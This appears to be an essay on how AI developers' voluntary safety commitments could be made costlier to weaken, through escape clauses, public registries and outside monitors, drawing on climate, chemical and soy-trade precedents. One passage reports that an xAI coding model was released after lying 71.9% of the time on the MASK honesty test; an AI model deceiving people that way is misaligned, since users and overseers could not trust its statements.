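In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) thinks companies should make few binding promises about the future. He developed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy, though he writes here for himself. He argues from four premises.

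Karnofsky argues, first, that nobody can see far enough ahead to write good rules. Tests did not clearly show when a model became dangerous, as the people who designed the rules in 2023 had expected them to. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The next levels seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without something close to a pause, possibly for years.

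Karnofsky's second premise is that harsh consequences distort risk assessment. If calling a model dangerous forces the company to stop, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that it isn't dangerous. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure".

Third, people follow only the letter of a rule they think is unreasonable. He worries that Anthropic's focus on a few measures against model weight theft took effort away from duller security work that would have helped against many more threats. Burdensome rules that add little safety can also turn staff and the public against safety work in general.

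The fourth premise is that a company gains little by slowing down alone. Karnofsky believes that if Anthropic paused, some rivals close behind would treat this as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist while the evidence remained ambiguous. He accepts that a pause might be right in some future circumstances but doubts anyone can specify them in advance. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

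He would rather companies publish ambitious but achievable goals and suffer embarrassment when they miss them. Some evidence for this comes from his account of the old policy. He says it got many departments to cooperate on filters against weapons questions, mostly because everyone knew the goal was public and the leadership backed it.

The premises about foresight and the letter of the rule are persuasive, and Anthropic's record supports them. The premise about distorted assessment is a good argument against letting a company decide whether it has crossed its own threshold. An outside judge would greatly reduce the pressure to distort the assessment, but removing the consequence of crossing the threshold also removes the reason to have one.

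The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, before any deal with China, to buy time and to show China that the effort is serious. This argument is mainly about countries and applies only partly to a single company. More directly relevant, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had put off training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). So the company now sees some value in slowing down alone, at least for six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes these as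 first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, it can end the 14-day wait without withdrawing from any formal commitment.

All four premises are about what a company should promise to do. None of them is a reason to reject a notice period or a list of the duties that a revision removed. A company can make modest promises and still ensure that weakening them is slow and conspicuous. Karnofsky himself wants some friction in the revision process, though less than he faced in the year it took him to get version 3.0 adopted.

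### Reliance and trust

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit openly and early that it would not keep the pledge. But he objects that people had relied on it, and that having a good reason to break a promise doesn't remove the consequences of breaking it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, supplied much of the evidence. He recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. The text had always allowed revisions, but he says anyone who predicted one could expect to be dismissed or insulted. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but he wants the company held to account for having promised it.

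Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, thought the firmer impression had given the company an answer to critics, recruits who cared about safety, and an argument for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the policy was supposed to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work. But he agreed that the early text and many statements by staff, including his own, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he called this poor judgement.

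In the earlier formula, these critics contribute to L, the loss that outsiders impose when they notice a departure. Mowshowitz makes this point himself. Karnofsky regrets that people treat any loosening as dishonourable, but their anger enforced the commitment, and a company that persuades them to judge each revision only on its merits has reduced the loss it would suffer by leaving. Mowshowitz now wants Anthropic to replace "committed" with "intending".

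Much of the damage arose because the policy's text allowed revision at any time while employees described it as binding. One sentence at the top of a policy could prevent this mismatch by stating which duties the company may change at will and which it may not weaken before a given date.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first and then warmed to it. They expect dropping the pledge to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other developers will copy the retreat without adopting the new reporting. They also observe that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax, and now starts from weaker ones that it will tighten if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. They weigh these concerns against the Risk Reports, which no other frontier developer matched,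 and the Roadmap. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They think whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and what other companies do. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals.

### Escape clauses and what they should cost

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made commitments that depend on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and to stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind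 set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, where it said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That wording has no trigger that an outsider could date, and Google DeepMind could use it without leaving a trace, whereas OpenAI would have to announce its adjustment.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, competitors' behaviour triggers duties instead of lifting them. If Anthropic is about to build an extremely capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at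 similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic itself judges whether each condition holds, and Karnofsky concedes that a company often can't know how careful its competitors are.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that have agreed to keep tariffs low but can't predict how hard their own industries will press for protection. When the pressure spikes, a government in a rigid agreement breaks it, and cooperation collapses. An escape clause lets the government raise the tariff temporarily and remain a member if it accepts a penalty. This makes the agreement easier to sign and longer-lived. Without the penalty, governments would claim an emergency whenever they liked. If the penalty were too large, they would go back to breaking the agreement.

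An escape clause has to cost enough to deter routine use, but less than abandoning the promise. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI developer would gain $200 million in an ordinary year by ignoring a promise and $2 billion in a rare crisis, and that abandoning the promise altogether would cost it $1 billion. Without an escape clause, the developer keeps its word in ordinary years and abandons the promise in the crisis. With a clause that costs $400 million to use, it still keeps its word in ordinary years, but in the crisis it pays to suspend the promise for a time and remains bound afterwards. It would use a $100 million clause every year and would never use a $1.5 billion one, because abandoning the promise would cost less.

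METR's original 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky quotes at length, included a clause that let a developer keep scaling if it believed that others' scaling posed unacceptable risks and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause, that its own scaling was no longer safe, and that the danger was immediate. This requirement discourages use of the clause, because a company that says this about its own product can expect questions from customers, insurers and regulators. The proposal did not clearly require the developer to tell the public, and a drafter should add that.

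Karnofsky now doubts that such a declaration would work. He expects that, while the evidence stays ambiguous, the declaration would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they can scrap a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. If he is right, making the declaration is too easy, and the drafter needs to add a penalty that doesn't depend on public alarm, such as a payment. The wording could also be too severe for developers to use, since few executives would sign a statement that their product poses an immediate danger of catastrophe if they could leave the commitment any other way.

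Anthropic never invoked its escape clause. It rewrote the policy instead, with the approval of its own board and no required notice. This follows from Rosendorff and Milner's logic, by which a company will amend its policy if that is less burdensome than using the escape clause. Weakening the text therefore has to be more burdensome than using the clause. The clause should depend on facts that outsiders can check, such as a rival's release of a model without published safety tests, and each use should expire after a fixed period unless the company declares it again.

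## Public registries and records of changes

Even if a commitment requires the company to list every duty it removes, someone has to check that list against the old text. Few customers or reporters will do this, but they may look at a public registry that shows what each company promised, how the wording has changed and whether the promise still applies. A good registry raises p, the chance that outsiders notice a departure. It doesn't make them act, and the evidence from other industries on whether they do is mostly discouraging.

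### How much companies leave out

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured what readers would miss if they relied on a company's own account of a revision to its safety framework, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that have published one. Seven had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, counting each commitment once for every pair it appeared in.

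Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what a result would lead to. Zhu coded a material change as announced if someone who had read only the company's account would know that that specific commitment had changed, and in which direction. The change was partially announced if the account identified the commitment or its general type but not what had happened to it, and silent otherwise.

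With M for the number of material changes, S for the silent ones and P for the partially announced ones, there are two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was 64% (252/392), and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, was 30% (118/392). In a typical partial announcement, Microsoft's changelog listed "Adjusting the update cadence" when the company had gone from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve.

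xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves them out of the rate because there is no account to check the changes against. If their 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be about 71%. A registry should count them that way, since otherwise a company could avoid a bad score by explaining nothing.

Of 306 changes that companies made to existing commitments, 75% loosened the commitment by weakening it, removing it, or moving it to another document or to a non-binding section. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If each counts as a strengthening, loosening makes up just under half of all material changes.

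Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies hinted at the affected area about equally often in both cases, but they were less likely to make clear that a promise had become weaker than that one had become stronger. There were exceptions, such as Meta, which stated plainly in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

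Longer accounts were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words but left out 58 of 86 material changes on the strict reading. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave out less, though eight revisions are too few to be confident about that.

### A threshold that lost its number

For example, Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework with version 3.0 in September 2025. Zhu found 32 material changes: 17 weakenings, 7 strengthenings and 8 additions. The company fully announced 8 of them, partially announced 11 and left out 13. The strict omission rate, which counts partial announcements as omissions, is 24/32, or 75%. The lenient rate, which doesn't, is 13/32, or 41%. The company fully announced none of the 17 weakenings.

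One of them concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 set a danger level at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened".

The old text gave 2x only as an example, but it also fixed the years for comparison. The "historical rates" in the new text could come to include years in which AI was already speeding up the research. The old level also covered a model that "can" accelerate progress this much, while the new one covers only a model that people have already used to do so. An outsider could have tried to check the old level against published estimates of progress, but it is hard to say what those estimates should be compared with under the new one.

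Google DeepMind published a list of six changes with version 3.1 in April 2026, and its strict rate fell to 48%, the lowest of the eight. There were only six weakenings this time, but the company again did not fully announce any of them.

### How far to trust these figures

The biggest weakness of the study is that no second human coded the data. Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result and made the final decisions. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and every independent check used further runs of that model or other Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The codes from two of these other models closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material. They matched much less well on how fully a company had announced a change, where agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

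The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how finely the document is divided. The strict rate is 49% when counted by section, treating a section as announced if the company announced any change in it. Nobody has made the same count for standards in other industries, so it's impossible to say whether 64% is unusually bad.

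The figures also don't show an intention to hide anything. Whoever writes a changelog may describe the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. A second person should recode a sample, which would take fairly little work because Zhu has released the texts and the coding.

### What a registry should contain

A registry needs a separate entry for each commitment. An entry recording only that Anthropic has a safety framework would not have changed when the company dropped its pause pledge. Zhu counted 69 commitments in the version before that change, so splitting a framework into entries takes real work, but most of it needs doing only once.

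The keeper also needs its own dated copy of every version. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in early 2025 Meta narrowed its framework this way to exclude models that only match the most capable ones. Anthropic has removed three older versions of its legal compliance framework from the site that hosts it, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. The registry should publish a hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them.

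Each entry should have a status, such as in force, lapsed, replaced or withdrawn, and the date that status took effect. The registry's keeper should never delete an entry, even when the company asks to leave.

The keeper should publish a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts beside the status. Zhu tested one on Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The comparison marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written notes fully identified three. But a marked-up comparison also shows every corrected comma, and readers have to work out whether each promise became stronger or weaker. The keeper should therefore label each material change as stronger, weaker, mixed, moved, removed or new, and let the company publish a reply.

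An entry for Google DeepMind's lost threshold might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Level at which AI-driven acceleration of AI research counts as dangerous |
| Text from 4 February 2025 | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" |
| Text from 22 September 2025 | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Status | Replaced on 22 September 2025 |
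| Direction | Weaker: no figure, no fixed baseline |
| Company's account | Definitions "sharpened"; loss of the figure not mentioned |
| Company's reply | None received |

The last line is invented. Companies will dispute the direction label, so the signatories shouldn't choose the keeper, provide most of its funding or be able to veto its entries.

### The trackers that already exist

The non-profit METR keeps a simple registry, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the companies that have published a framework, with the dates of publication and the latest update. Visitors can tell from the list alone that a document changed, but not what changed in it.

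The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, goes further with its Watchtower, a site that, according to Zhu, logs edits to the companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. The site also covers alleged breaches. Gallagher describes several in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the project. In August 2025, for instance, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI justified the release by saying that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

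According to Zhu's comparison, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk in June 2026 and published no account of the change. A registry entry that recorded both this withdrawal and the apparent breach ten months earlier would be more damning than a record of either event alone.

The Midas Project also questions companies directly. Google had promised to run new evaluations when an update materially improved a model's performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the model whose evaluations Google cited. When the project asked about this, a spokesperson first said the older evaluations applied, then said, when asked again, that Google had done further ones. The inquiry produced a little more information, but Gallagher doesn't report that any company reversed a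 decision because of the tracker.

Much of this work involves judgement. OpenAI, for example, responded to one alleged breach of its framework by calling the wording "ambiguous", and nobody has the authority to settle the dispute. The Midas Project also campaigns, and Zhu notes that it has not published a defined measure or a test of whether two people would classify the same edit the same way. A registry that wants both critics and defenders of the companies to accept its entries should record what changed separately from its opinion of whether a company broke its word.

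### The label "commitment removed"

Companies that promise to cut their carbon emissions have had a registry of this kind for years. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks whether a company's climate targets fit the Paris Agreement. A company that commits to setting a target appears on SBTi's public dashboard and has 24 months to submit the target for approval.

SBTi used to delete companies from its dashboard if they missed the deadline. *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) rebuilt the record from old copies of the dashboard in the Internet Archive. A single later copy could omit up to a quarter of the companies listed at an earlier date. Since early 2023, SBTi has kept companies that miss the deadline on the dashboard and marked them "commitment removed". SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period*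 (2023) calls this "a major disincentive" to making commitments without acting on them.

SBTi announced the label about two months before it took effect, and a company that withdrew in that window left no trace. Kaspereit found that the number of missing companies rose only slightly at the end of the window, from 68 to 79. Many others either did not expect the label or did not mind it.

The largest batch of labels came in March 2024, after a campaign that 1,045 companies had joined. SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024) analysed 971 of them and found that 284, or 29%, had lost at least one commitment, including 235 that had lost a commitment to set a net-zero target. The analysis left out companies that used the window to withdraw silently, so 29% is somewhat too low. Stone, in *Commitment removed*, names Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble among the companies affected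 around that time.

Of the companies that lost a net-zero commitment, 60% still had an approved near-term target. SBTi also heard from 62 companies that had not submitted targets, and 92% said they still meant to, though a company that has given up is less likely to respond. Some companies admitted that they had lost track of their commitment, partly because of staff turnover, and a reminder would have helped them more than a penalty.

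According to Kaspereit, the companies that had received the label by September 2024 were worth $6.7 trillion, more than a tenth of the market value of all the listed companies that had ever joined. Kaspereit also found that existing research covered why companies commit and set targets, but not yet removals. There seems to be no published measurement of the label's effect on a company's share price or sales. Companies may not have had much to lose. The Regulatory Review's *SBTi, Climate Pledges, and Share Prices* describes a study of large US companies that found little evidence that joining raised share prices.

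In December 2025, SBTi's *Forging the Next Chapter* (2025) set out a plan to label removed commitments "Previous Commitment", a milder term that could equally describe a promise a company had kept. By August 2026, SBTi had gone back to "commitment removed". A registry's rules should fix the status terms in advance, since its keeper may come under pressure to soften them.

### When publicity costs a company something

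Companies have faced very few consequences for publicly missing climate targets. Lu and co-authors (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, and another 320 stopped reporting on them before anyone could tell whether they had been met. The media covered three of the 88 failures. The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices and no significant change in media sentiment or environmental ratings. Yet an earlier version of the study, *Accountability of corporate emissions reduction targets*, shows that media sentiment and environmental scores had improved when the same targets were new.

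Companies that stopped reporting on their climate targets probably missed them more often than companies that disclosed an outcome. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that about 12% of the companies that disclosed an outcome had missed their targets. The researchers estimated that 63% of a group of 117 companies that had stopped reporting would have missed theirs. They could not name the companies because their agreement with CDP, the organisation that collects the data, forbade it. Whoever sets up a registry should secure the right to publish names before collecting any data.

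Publicity worked better for toxic chemicals. Since the late 1980s, US law has required many industrial plants to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

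The inventory probably contributed to those cuts, but it's hard to say how much, because regulators were tightening air pollution rules in the same years. Plants estimate their own releases, and *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, 2006) found that air monitors did not always show the large drops that companies had reported.

Several differences may explain why investors reacted to the chemical figures and not to missed climate targets. The inventory was compulsory, so a plant could not avoid attention by dropping out. It gave a quantity for each plant, which made polluters easy to rank. Much of the information was also new to investors, who could expect lawsuits and clean-up bills to follow. Most of the missed climate targets never reached the news, and they were hard to sue over.

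An AI registry will look more like the climate case unless somebody uses it to make decisions. SBTi (2026) reports that businesses use its dashboard to track their suppliers and that investors also consult it. A hospital or government department could do the same with AI developers, for example by requiring a developer to explain any safety commitment that the registry shows it weakened in the past year. The registry would then affect L as well as p, because a developer could lose a sale by silently revising a commitment.

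### How a registry fails

If a commitment is too vague to check, such as a promise to keep risk "acceptable", the keeper should mark it "not checkable" instead of "in force", which readers might take as praise. SBTi's label is also unclear, because it covers both a company that has given up and one that is a few months late. The keeper should give the reason for each status, if known.

Entries also go out of date. SBTi updates its dashboard nearly every week, but a small non-profit that follows hundreds of AI commitments may fall behind, and readers could mistake an old entry for evidence that a promise is still being kept. Every entry should show when someone last checked it. Outsiders also need to be able to check the registry's keeper. In June 2024 SBTi added a test to block automated visitors to its dashboard, and according to Kaspereit this stopped the Internet Archive from saving copies.

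A registry that covers only published commitments will make companies that never made any look better than they should. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twenty companies that joined the Seoul commitments and twelve that have published a framework. The registry should have a row for every major developer, marked "no commitment" for those that have made none. Readers could then compare a company that promised an audit and withdrew with rivals that never promised one.

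A permanent record of withdrawals could also deter companies from making commitments, or lead them to make vaguer ones. SBTi's labels may have deterred some companies. New companies almost stopped appearing on its dashboard between July and November 2023, as the labels were being introduced, but Kaspereit can't tell whether companies were holding back or SBTi had merely paused its updates. If the labels did deter companies, the effect doesn't seem to have lasted, because SBTi reported in December 2025 that target submissions had risen 9% in a year.

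Deterring some companies from making commitments would be welcome if they were the ones that meant to withdraw. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) studied a sample of 1,972 large companies, of which 70 had long-term net-zero pledges in 2019 and 1,236 had them in 2024. It found little evidence that companies made large or immediate cuts in emissions after pledging, though the estimates were consistent with gradual cuts. Losing a few hundred such pledges might have done the climate little harm in the short run. An AI registry covers far fewer companies, and if two or three leading developers stopped publishing precise commitments to avoid a bad entry, outsiders would know less. The registry's keeper can reduce that risk by recording strengthened commitments as prominently as weakened ones and by showing how long each company has kept its commitments.

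## Outside monitors

A registry records what a company has promised, but not whether it keeps the promise. For example, a company may still promise an audit after it has stopped giving the auditor any data. Detecting this takes a monitor, an outside body with enough access to tell whether the company is keeping its commitment. A good monitor raises p, the chance that outsiders notice, both when a company breaks a commitment and when it rewrites one. But the company usually chooses the monitor, and it can grant or withdraw the monitor's access.

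### What a monitor needs

A monitor that reads only the company's own report can find bad reasoning in it but not missing facts, so monitors need to choose their own samples of records and speak to staff without managers present. If the company refuses a request, the monitor should be free to say publicly what it asked for. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators who work inside AI companies may not achieve much if they have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

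Pay affects what monitors report, and a study in India provides unusually good evidence for this. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

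Auditors under the old system reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone.

Some redaction is reasonable because AI companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that a thief could use. The contract should list the kinds of information the company may remove, name a third party to settle disputes about what the list covers, and let the monitor state how each redaction affected its conclusions. It should also limit how long the company can delay a report, because a company that can hold one back for sixty days could release the model in the meantime.

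The monitor also needs some protection from dismissal, such as a fixed term that runs past the next major release. Otherwise, a company could end the contract when it learns that the monitor is about to publish something damaging. And somebody has to act on the findings, because a monitor has little effect on L, the loss that outsiders impose when they notice a withdrawal.

### Making a monitor's departure public

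Securities and Exchange Commission rules require a company listed on a US stock exchange to file a public notice within four business days if its auditor resigns, declines to continue or is dismissed. The notice must state which of these happened and whether the auditor had qualified its opinion of the company's accounts in the past two years. It must also describe any serious disagreement between the company and the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit.

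The company then has to show its account to the departing auditor and ask for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees. It also files that letter publicly, normally within ten business days of the notice. This is the best part of the rule for a designer to copy, because it gives the dismissed party a right of reply. A weakness of the rule is that a company doesn't have to give its reason for changing auditors. Even so, Wells and Loudder (1997), in *The Market Effects of Auditor Resignations*, found that share prices tended to fall when companies disclosed a resignation.

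The rule covers financial auditors only. An AI developer could accept a similar duty in its contract with a safety monitor. If the monitor's access ended or shrank, the developer would have to announce this within four business days, list the requests it had refused, and publish the monitor's reply in full. The monitor should have the right to publish first if the developer misses the deadline.

The imaginary developer from earlier illustrates how much such a notice has to cost. It would gain $500 million by dropping its audit promise and lose $1 billion if outsiders noticed. With a monitor in place, outsiders have a 0.9 chance of noticing, so the expected cost of dropping the promise is $900 million and the developer keeps it. If the developer first dismisses the monitor and the chance falls to 0.3, the expected cost falls to $300 million. Dismissing the monitor would then have to cost the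 developer at least $200 million to deter it.

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In July 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the main soy traders in Brazil agreed not to buy soy grown on newly deforested land in the Amazon. Analysts compared satellite images of the clearing with maps of soy fields to find the farms responsible. The traders, who bought around 90% of the region's soy, then stopped buying from those farms. A working group of traders and environmental organisations, which the government later joined, oversaw the system.

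*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) measured what new soy fields replaced. In the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 that share was about 1%, although the area under soy had grown by 1.3 million hectares. In the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, which the moratorium didn't cover, 11% to 23% of each year's expansion from 2007 to 2013 replaced native vegetation.

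These figures don't isolate the moratorium's effect, because the government was tightening its own enforcement in the same years and soy prices had fallen. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) tries to isolate it by comparing land suited to soy with unsuitable land, inside and outside the Amazon, before and after the agreement. It estimates that the moratorium prevented 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade, plus or minus 9,000, and concludes that the moratorium depended on public satellite monitoring and public land registers.

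*Deforestation slowdown in the Brazilian Amazon: prices or policies?* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2015) attributes a larger effect to government policy. It estimates that conservation policies introduced from 2004 prevented about 73,000 square kilometres of clearing between 2005 and 2009, or 56% of what would otherwise have happened. The two estimates cover different years and areas, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Together they suggest that the moratorium reduced deforestation but accounts for less than half of the fall.

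The arrangement was severe for farmers because satellites made land clearing easy to detect and a farm that broke the rule lost most of its possible buyers. The traders had set up nothing comparable for themselves, and any of them could leave.

Pressure on the soy traders rose sharply in 2025. In August, the investigative arm of Brazil's antitrust authority ordered them to suspend the moratorium while it examined whether they were acting as a cartel. The authority's tribunal later postponed the order until 1 January 2026, and in November a Supreme Court justice halted the proceedings. Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, had already passed a law withdrawing tax benefits from companies that joined agreements stricter than Brazilian law. That law also took effect on 1 January 2026. Reuters reported that signatories together received about 4.7 billion reais in such benefits from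 2019 to 2024, or roughly 780 million reais a year.

Within days, the vegetable oil industry association Abiove, whose members include the largest traders, announced that it was leaving the moratorium, which had lasted more than nineteen years. Satellite monitoring could still detect every cleared field, but that put no pressure on a trader that had decided to buy the soy anyway. Anyone designing an AI commitment that relies on customers to enforce it, for instance by having cloud providers refuse to host untested models, should work out what those customers would lose if they stopped enforcing it.

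### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation with very little outside checking. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. From 1989 every member had to sign up to its principles and codes on matters such as pollution prevention and community safety. Members reported their own progress, and for years the association neither published each company's results nor expelled any member for poor performance.

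King and Lenox (2000) tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using the federal inventory of toxic releases to follow about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Members cleaned up more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation.

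Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a similar result with later data and a method designed to account for companies having chosen to join. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* they estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. But their companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership cut accidents by about three a year for every hundred plants, or roughly 69%.

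Pollution and accidents may have responded differently because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and is hard to conceal, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary code without sanctions can help companies do what already serves their interests. For example, AI companies' promises to protect their model weights from theft would then need less monitoring than their promises to delay a profitable release.

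*Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes. The forestry programme, which did expel members, attracted companies that were cleaner than average for their industry, whereas Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones. The US chemical association began requiring independent certification in the mid-2000s, after the period these studies mostly cover.

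### Factory audits and the Fair Food Program

A monitor can also certify a dangerous site. In August 2012 the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi received certification under SA8000, a widely used standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. The factory burned down on 11 September, killing more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but that doesn't explain how the exits had passed an inspection.

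The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed seven months later and killed 1,134 people. Auditors had visited at least two of the clothing factories inside. The auditing firms replied that the audits covered working conditions, not the strength of the building. That may well be accurate, but a buyer who saw a passed audit could easily have assumed that someone had checked the building's safety. The disaster led brands and unions to sign the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding agreement with its own inspectors.

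Factories commonly paid for audits like these, knew roughly when to expect them, and could choose a more lenient auditor. Workers who told an inspector the truth risked losing their jobs or their factory's orders.

The Fair Food Program, which covers most of Florida's tomato farms, gives workers a much larger part. A farmworkers' group, the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, started it in 2010 and signed legally binding agreements with buyers such as McDonald's and Walmart. The buyers pay a small premium, originally a penny a pound, which growers pass on to workers. The buyers also agree to stop purchasing from any grower the programme suspends.

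A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, audits the farms and aims to interview at least half of the workers on each. It also runs a 24-hour complaints line, so it can learn of problems that occur when its auditors aren't there. A farm is suspended for forced labour or for failing to dismiss a supervisor who commits sexual assault. Unlike the soy traders, the buyers can't simply stop enforcing the rules while their agreements last, because the workers' coalition can take them to arbitration.

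The evidence that the programme succeeded comes mostly from its own records and from researchers who visited the farms, with no comparison group of similar farms outside the programme. Its design still makes it the most useful of these cases for AI, because staff at an AI company will often know about a breach long before an inspector does.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", partly to verify that the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar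 to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

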